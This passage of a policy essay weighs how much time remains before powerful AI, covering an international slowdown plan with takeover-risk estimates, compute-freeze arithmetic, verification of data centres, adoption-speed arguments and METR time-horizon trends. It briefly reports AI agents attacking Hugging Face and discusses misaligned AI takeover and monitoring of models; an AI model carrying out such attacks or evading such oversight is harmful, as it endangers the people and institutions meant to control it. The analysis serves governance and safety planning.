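Alexander gives three reasons why the agreement can't last much longer than a decade or two. Governments leave agreements, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed might eventually succeed, though the group calculates that this would take more than ten years. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may need so little hardware that anyone could hide it. This is why the scenario's governments go as fast as they safely can.

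The more likely failure is that governments never sign. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's six authors, had already tied safety plans to the time available in his post *Plans A, B, C, and D*. *AI 2040* uses the same letters. A company with a few months to spare can do little more than monitor the kind of model it already has, whereas a decade would let researchers replace that kind of model with one they understand. Hamamoto gives Lifland's estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029, and the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

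| Plan | Time from automated coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that this plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: the US sabotages Chinese AI and uses the longer lead for safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
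| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D, but "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. In an interview, Kokotajlo puts the odds of Plan A or something like it happening slightly higher, at 5 to 20%. Even if it happened, he would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

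Lifland puts the chance of takeover 15 percentage points lower under Plan C than under Plan D, although Plan C adds only about five weeks. If he is right, a company's willingness to take care matters a lot even when it gains almost no time. But he still gives Plan C a 60% chance of ending in takeover.

### What freezing computing power would gain

Plan A stops training for about a year and then lets computing power grow under supervision. A simpler policy would freeze the computing power available for training and let research continue. How much time this gains depends on how much of AI progress comes from hardware rather than better algorithms.

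Suppose computing power grows by a factor *c* each year, and algorithms improve so that the same hardware achieves *a* times as much. Together they multiply a company's effective computing power by *c* × *a* each year. If powerful AI is *T* years away, it requires (*c* × *a*)^*T* times today's effective computing power. After a freeze only *a* remains, so the wait becomes

*T* × (1 + ln *c* / ln *a*)

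If computing power grows 5-fold a year (*c* = 5) and algorithms improve 3-fold (*a* = 3), effective computing power grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. With computing power frozen, algorithms alone would take about 4.9 years to produce the same gain. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the two-year gain is 900-fold, but algorithms alone would produce it in only about 3.8 years. The faster algorithms improve, the less a freeze helps, which is a serious problem if AI is about to speed up research on algorithms.

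A freeze on hardware may also slow algorithms, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and some improvements only show up in very large training runs. If a freeze halved the pace of algorithmic progress, so that a 3-fold improvement took two years instead of one, powerful AI that was two years away would become about 9.9 years away, almost the whole decade. If algorithms didn't slow, a freeze would yield ten years only if powerful AI would otherwise be about four years away. The freeze would gain less time if companies moved chips from serving customers to research, or if AI researchers made better use of each experiment.

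In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed restricting experiments directly. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe a pause of perhaps ten years. People could keep using today's AI during the pause.

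### Whether both countries would have reason to hold back

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks that safety depends on the ability to restrain AI development, as well as on technical progress and good estimates of the risk. He disputes the common assumption that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks for himself.

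In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction and otherwise shapes the world order. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60% and the rival otherwise shapes the order. If both go slowly, the chance of extinction falls to 10% and the resulting order is somewhere between the two. Suppose the country values extinction at 0, its own order at 100, the rival's order at 40 and one in between at 70.

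| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The country rushes and gets there first | 50% × 100 = 50 | 50% × 100 = 50 |
| The country holds back | 40% × 40 = 16 | 90% × 70 = 63 |

The country should rush if its rival rushes and hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. An agreement is easier to keep in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma because neither side gains by breaking it while the other complies.

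The result depends on how much each government dislikes the other's victory. If a government always values a shared order at the midpoint between its own order and its rival's, holding back stops being the best reply once the rival's order is worth less than about 11. A government that considers its rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction would rush regardless. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in the risk would also rush. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country, where a government can bind all the companies at once.

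### What companies and governments did in 2026

Companies paused in 2026, but for weeks rather than years. OpenAI halted parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's September post, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week stop to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

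UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no particular safety incident prompted Anthropic's six-week postponement, and smaller experiments continued. Amodei said he would extend it if progress on security by January did not satisfy him. But in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy makes sense for one company in a race, and it is also why Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project want collective restraint.

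Many AI company employees seem to want the option of slowing down. By the evening of 28 July, 1,095 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Fortune (2026) reports that they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

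Governments have done less. Nautilus reports that both the American and Chinese governments have refused to slow AI through regulation. But they have agreed to talk. Axios reports that after a September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. These talks could lead to negotiations, but the United States is still very far from letting Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

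### How ready verification is

To verify an agreement, each country has to check that the other's declared data centres are doing only what their owners claim, and that the other has no undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that a serious effort, including designing and installing special hardware, could let countries verify compliance with rules for AI development in data centres within a few years. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. According to 80,000 Hours, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

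Existing equipment is much smaller in scale. In *AI Verification is needed*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot it is building on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot copies data passing through the network and repeats some of the declared computation to see whether the results match. If Christiano's one-year scenario is right, nothing like this will be ready in time for large data centres. Governments would have to start with crude methods, such as counting chips, sending inspectors and stopping training altogether, as in Plan A's first year.

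Even with better equipment, governments would still have to decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan details how governments would monitor companies but has no procedure for deciding which training runs may go ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and are not convenient places to put hostages. These are good objections to the plan as a finished treaty, but they matter less for a first agreement that only stops new training runs, since inspectors would have no difficult cases to decide.

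### If a rival overtakes or cheats

A common objection is that China would overtake the United States during a pause. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. He would now regulate at home first and then invite China to match the rules. But China could keep advancing until it caught up, so an American pause can safely last only about as long as the American lead. Lifland accepts this limit. He would pause immediately and try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

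Cheating is harder to assess because it depends on how quickly algorithms improve. A secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips has about 1/67 of its computing power. If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year and the project could use every improvement, it would make up that difference in about 3.8 years. By this measure alone, delaying it for ten years would require algorithms to improve no more than about 1.5-fold a year. The AI Futures Project gets its longer estimate from a more detailed model, but Plan A still depends on slower progress in algorithms, and its open research would help anyone with hidden chips. The scenario's governments try to compensate by steering companies towards bigger training runs instead of new algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it.

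That choice creates a new danger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the chips built up during a slowdown could make a later race far more explosive. If the risk that AI causes human extinction is 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, the slowdown could greatly increase the danger. If the risk is already 99%, making the explosion 100 times faster can't raise it much. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to solve this by removing the extra chips if the deal fails. Friedman doubts that it would keep the peace, since easily destroyed data centres may tempt a government to strike first or to react to a false alarm. A freeze on chips would avoid the build-up, but economic growth from AI would be much slower.

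### What a delay would cost

A delay also postpones any benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith supposes that safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths and eliminate a 0.1% yearly risk of other disasters that could end civilisation. On those generous assumptions, another year of delay is worth it for people alive today if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points, and for civilisation as a whole if it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 points.

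Ten years of delay would therefore have to reduce the risk by about 7.5 points to benefit people alive today. By Lifland's estimates, the risk is 47 points lower under Plan A than in a race, which is easily enough. If the total risk from AI were only 5%, no delay could remove more than 5 points, so a decade's delay would not benefit people alive today, though it might still be worthwhile for future generations. The answer depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith cites an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive now and finds that a pause should last a few years at most, even if the initial risk is very high. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and expects several years of delay to be worthwhile, and possibly many more. He also worries that an international body strong enough to enforce a delay could concentrate power dangerously.

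Plan A's supporters reply that people would not have to wait for most of the benefits. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, three years before AI matches the top experts in every field, and expert-level AI later helps cure diseases. The growth figure comes from the group's own economic model, which the group is uncertain about. Others fear that a pause might never end, but Grace (2026) doubts this in *Live disagreements with people around me*, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology.

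### What would show that delay is possible

The best technical evidence would come from a test in which inspectors monitor a full-size data centre while its owners try to hide a training run. If the inspectors reliably caught it, the main remaining question would be how many chips are undeclared. The United States and China could estimate this by exchanging lists of their large data centres and checking them against factory records. Finding about 1% of chips unaccounted for would support Plan A's assumptions, while 10% would be enough for a substantial secret project.

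Companies could provide evidence sooner. If Anthropic extended its delay beyond January on safety grounds while a rival released a better model, it would show that a conditional pause can survive competition. Researchers could also compare how quickly algorithms improve in groups with many chips and groups with few. If progress is much slower in the groups with few chips, a freeze could turn two years into most of a decade. If it is only slightly slower, governments would have to limit the research itself, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

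## The view that a decade or more remains

Plan A would use an international agreement to create ten years for safety work. Some experts think there will probably be that much time even without an agreement. Some expect organisations to take decades to make full use of AI. Others think that today's models lack abilities nobody yet knows how to give them, or that language models are the wrong kind of system. Still others think nobody can predict when powerful AI will arrive, so governments should prepare for both a two-year and a twenty-year wait.

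### Why adoption takes longer than invention

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known case for a slow transformation, *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy enormously, but over decades. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption begins when people and businesses decide to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a slow transformation the median outcome and give no probabilities.

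The last and slowest stage in their framework is adaptation, in which organisations change how they work. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) illustrates this with the electrification of factories. A steam engine used to drive all of a factory's machines through belts and gears, and owners at first replaced the engine with an electric generator, which did not work well. It took them 40 years to learn that electricity could power machines wherever they stood, which let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. Narayanan thinks this kind of change has not really started for AI, even in software engineering.

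He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly, a project would still take two-thirds as long as before, so engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast.

Low reliability also slows adoption. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Benchmarks usually give both agents the same score. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

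This argument doesn't require models to stop improving. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Their thesis doesn't depend on one model being weak, and it implies little about when powerful AI will arrive. Under their thesis, a company could build powerful AI in 2028 and hospitals could still be reorganising around it in the 2050s.

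### What slow adoption would mean for safety

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, regulators can write rules as AI enters each industry and correct them after accidents. Interpretability tools could improve alongside AI products, starting where mistakes do the most harm, and would not all have to be ready by one date. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose drastic measures against a predicted superintelligence, which would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, for example, could concentrate power and increase inequality.

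However, slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more than it delays the dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did damage before any business had adopted them. Resilience would help against such attacks, but thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies would have to improve their defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that organisations change slowly.

Narayanan has since paid more attention to what happens inside AI companies. In April 2025 he and Kapoor rejected the idea of a fast takeoff. By July 2026 he was defending the framework as valid "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. In a note that September, he wrote that a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could end human control and was a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026)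 also supports laws to keep humans in control of how AI develops its successors. Its author works at OpenAI and finds the debate about self-improvement "dramatically oversimplified". Amodei's speed limit also targets the closed loop, so people who expect very different dates could agree on at least one law.

Narayanan also expects that AI could do 100% of the tasks in most office jobs, including research, without a sudden jump in progress, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He would be wrong about research if a company reached that level and its progress then became several times faster, and wrong about adoption if whole industries reorganised around AI within a few years.

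### Karpathy's decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He was thinking of agents that a company could employ much as it employs people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* contrasts Karpathy's "decade of agents" with the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that 2025 would be the year of agents.

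*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a summary of the interview, lists continual learning among the abilities that models still lack. An intern remembers her boss's corrections days later, but a model's training ends before customers use it, so it can only consult notes from earlier conversations. Karpathy also stressed reliability. In his experience with self-driving cars, each additional nine, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

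Karpathy's ten-year estimate is a guess based on experience. He had watched predictions succeed or fail for about 15 years, and he thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. "If I just average it out," he said, "it just feels like a decade to me" (*Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast*, 2025).

Two months later, new coding agents astonished Karpathy. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, quotes him in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* comparing them to a "powerful alien tool" and calls this a complete reversal. That overstates the change, because Karpathy was writing about programming and gave no new date for an agent that could replace an employee. But the episode weakens his argument. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning before the agents became useful, and more data, computing power and reinforcement learning seem to have been enough. An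 ability that looks essential may turn out to be unnecessary for at least some kinds of work.

Running a business is closer to what Karpathy had in mind. Wiblin describes Luna, a Claude-based agent that by July 2026 had managed a shop in San Francisco for about three months. The shop's bank balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. Luna was fairly good at daily operations but did almost no long-term strategic planning. If an agent like this ran a shop profitably for a year or two and learned from its mistakes without human help, Karpathy's estimate of a decade would look much too long.

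Ten years from October 2025 is October 2035, the end of the period in which Amodei expected a reliable interpretability scan. If both dates hold, the scan would probably be ready in time, and regulators could watch weaker agents fail at minor jobs before powerful ones arrive. But an agent that learns continually would soon differ from the model that researchers scanned or regulators approved, so both groups would have to keep checking it after release.

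### Whether language models are enough

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the more basic objection that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. In a 2022 paper he proposed a different design that would learn how the world works largely by observing it and predict its important features instead of every detail.

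LeCun has also argued, in lectures from 2023, that a language model's errors accumulate. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't repair them, whereas current models often notice a mistake and go back. Even without repairs, a model with a tenth of the error rate can write about ten times as much before it fails. Wiblin similarly argues that coding agents suddenly succeeded because the chance of failing at any one step became low enough for long tasks to work. Better training can therefore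 reduce the problem, so the calculation doesn't set a fixed limit on what language models can do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2001 that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the examples they learned from. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and recommended combining networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those of algebra or computer code. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Mother Jones (2026) described them in November as superhuman at mathematics. This is strong evidence against the view that language models could never reason well. It is weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar situations in ordinary life, because a computer can check many mathematical answers during training but can't easily check a business strategy. Agents that write and run their own programs already combine networks with symbols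 to some extent, so Marcus's recommendation may not take long to carry out.

In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun still did not expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence. The heads of the leading companies take some of the same gaps seriously. Kinas (2026) summarises January 2026 interviews with LeCun, Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and others, and lists continual learning, long-horizon planning, world models and robustness among the abilities under discussion.

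Even if language models are not enough for powerful AI, a decade may not remain. The time left depends on how long researchers need to find what is missing, and an important new idea could come next year or in 2045. LeCun himself is trying to build an alternative.

A new design would also use up some of the extra time. If it were a neural network, researchers could probably still apply sparse autoencoders to it, but they would have to find its circuits from scratch. Part of it might be easier to understand, for example if inspectors could read its world model's predictions directly. Legislators should define the systems they regulate by what they can do, so that a law still applies when companies stop using language models. LeCun and Marcus would be wrong if a language model trained by roughly today's methods had all six of Amodei's properties.

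### Ord's wide range of dates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive in *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay from March. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and was still 2038 in July 2026, but he doesn't claim that AI will take a long time. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of coming within five years.

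He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Many of them are also very uncertain themselves. Ord shows this with Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, the milestone closest to powerful AI, divided by American presidential term:

| Term | Kokotajlo's probability in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
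| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

One of the best-known advocates of short timelines gave about a one in four chance that more than a decade remained. He has since become much more worried. Mother Jones reported that he wrote in November that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all".

Ord compares a minister who picks whichever date for powerful AI suits him to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI safety may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

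Suppose a project is worthless unless it finishes before transformative AI arrives. If the chance that AI comes first is *P*, the project's expected value is 1 − *P* times its value if finished in time. To match a project that is useful immediately, its value if finished in time must be 1/(1 − *P*) times as large. Kokotajlo's milestone differs somewhat from Ord's, but the calculation is the same.

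| Forecast | Project finishes | Chance that AI comes first | How many times as valuable it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2031 | 20% | 1.25 |
| Ord | 2038 | 50% | 2 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | January 2033 | 63% | 2.7 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | January 2037 | 76% | 4.2 |

Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so long projects can be worthwhile even on Kokotajlo's March forecast. But far fewer people work on AI safety now than he expects later, which makes immediate work more valuable than the table implies.

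For interpretability, Ord's advice means funding both rough checks that companies can use next year and research that may take until the 2030s. For governance, it means preparing emergency measures now while training the staff of a future regulator. He warns against fitting long projects too closely to today's technology and politics, since nine years earlier there were no large language models. Despite his long median, he is still concerned about the risk, and in July he supported a moratorium on superintelligence.

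Such a wide forecast is hard to prove wrong. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord could reply that he had given it a small chance. One reader of his essay objected that people might argue for years about whether AI "could take over", so they might not agree on when transformative AI had arrived. A fairer test would compare many forecasts of smaller, clearly defined events. If people with narrow ranges were right about as often as they expected to be, Ord would have less reason to insist on a wide one.

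### Powerful AI without customers

The main reply to the argument about slow adoption is that an AI company can use AI to build better AI without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AIs. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people might soon build a system able to develop its own successor. A workforce of AIs could also look for the abilities that Karpathy, LeCun and Marcus consider missing.

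This is a good reply about the arrival of powerful AI, and Narayanan largely accepts it when he makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. The remaining disagreement is about how much faster research would go. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced all of its staff with AIs, the pace of progress might only double, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Progress might also become 10 or 20 times faster.

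If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes

1/(1 − *p*)

times as fast. Progress doubles if AI can eliminate half of the time, but a 20-fold speed-up requires it to eliminate 95%. Research that would have taken ten years then takes five years in one case and six months in the other. Even the doubling would therefore cost safety researchers half of their decade, unless AI helped them as much. The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers choose better experiments and need fewer of them.

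Chips are the clearest physical constraint. Wiblin says the number of machines that print them is growing by only about 20% a year, and expects the growth of computing power for training to slow by about 2030.

Judgement may be another constraint. Narayanan thinks AI remains much better at tasks with checkable answers, so self-improvement might make models faster and cheaper without making them more creative. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August 2026 follow-up which concluded that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results. Narayanan accepts that agents may soon overcome this weakness. He is more concerned that researchers who all rely on similar models will end up with similar ideas. He notes that by most measures science as a whole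 has slowed while individual scientists have become more productive.

Narayanan also points out that a cure for cancer would have to pass clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. The trials would delay the benefits of powerful AI but not its arrival, because Amodei's definition already allows for the physical world to slow a model down.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest such loop, each improvement leads AI to add another *r* times as large. The total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original improvement if *r* is below 1, and it grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. Naam's estimate implies an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI's contribution would add only about 11 to 25% to the original improvement. He warns that he could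 be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The evidence since then is mixed. Mother Jones reports that the research group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI, although Anthropic redacted the most important data. OpenAI published more data on its own models and found only a small increase.

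## Do rising benchmark scores mean powerful AI is near?

How fast AI is improving depends on what one measures. Many forecasts of powerful AI within a few years rely on benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One of the most influential, from METR, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. Horizons have grown from minutes to many hours since 2023. If this growth continues, models will complete year-long software projects around the end of the decade or sooner. But data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that in everyday research, agents are reliable only on much shorter tasks.

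### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to time how long tasks take people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finish it. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and software checks the results.

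Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/*b*).

For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, *h* is at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon is about 3.1 hours. A curve through those two points implies a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task, but 99% only for tasks of about four minutes. The four-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

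A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model can't reach a long horizon by solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, because METR would count them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore shows both kinds of unreliability that Narayanan distinguishes.

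### Horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The result depends partly on which tasks METR chooses. It first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by more than an hour. The first four figures in the table come from the January estimate. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so the correction makes little difference to the trend.

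A bigger problem is that the test has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more. If a model solves most of those, too few failures remain to show where its success rate drops to half, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Researchers call this saturation. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* traces the 80% horizon from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Mythos Preview, so models went from almost nothing to the test's limit in about six years. Saturation shows that models have mastered most of what a test contains, but not how many other abilities they still lack. When researchers then write a harder test, the models start low again.

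Estimates of how fast time horizons double vary mainly because they start in different years. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months and notes that the original paper based its suggestion of faster growth since 2024 on only six data points. A chart by Dror Poleg, which includes models up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole period.

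Some of the early growth in AI time horizons may have been easier than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of this easy range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so the growth between them exaggerates progress. But the horizon then rose about 12-fold above this range in the year to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every three months.

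### Extrapolating to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours. The horizon would have to double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, or 9.3 times starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
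| 16 hours, 50% success | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 65 months |

Counting from March 2026, these waits end between late 2027 and the summer of 2031. Four of the six end before 2030, the earliest year in which Amodei expected a reliable interpretability scan. Starting from Naam's figure of four hours at 80%, instead of 3.1 hours, would shorten the waits by only about six weeks at the four-month pace.

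The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast date for that coder forward by about six months. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires work lasting only weeks. At the same pace, a model with a 16-hour horizon would take 13 months (3.3 doublings) to reach four working weeks at 50% success, and 23 months at 80% success.

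However, this covers only one of Amodei's six properties, and only for software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Nobody knows what horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to the ability to plan a research programme in biology. If the right threshold were ten working years instead of one, powerful AI would arrive only about 13 months later, assuming horizons double every four months. But if the missing abilities don't improve along with the horizon, no horizon threshold will give the right date.

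### A second measure of the trend

Models eventually reach the top scores on individual tests, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single scale on which models released years apart can be compared. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's research, Epoch finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the company's own models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

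Naam describes a rule of thumb for converting these scores to time horizons. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point gain. Growth of 14 points a year then implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points implies 3.7 months. These figures agree well with the four-month estimate, but both measures have the weakness of relying heavily on tasks a computer can mark. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such conversions assume the relationship still holds for models beyond the range METR could test.

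### Whether computing power can sustain the trend

A trend can continue only if its causes do, and the main one is computing power. During the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts, and a scaling law relates this loss to the computing power *C* used in training:

loss = *L*₀ + *A*/*C*^α

*L*₀ is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the avoidable loss, and a hundred times removes about 21%. Steady improvement therefore requires computing power to keep multiplying.

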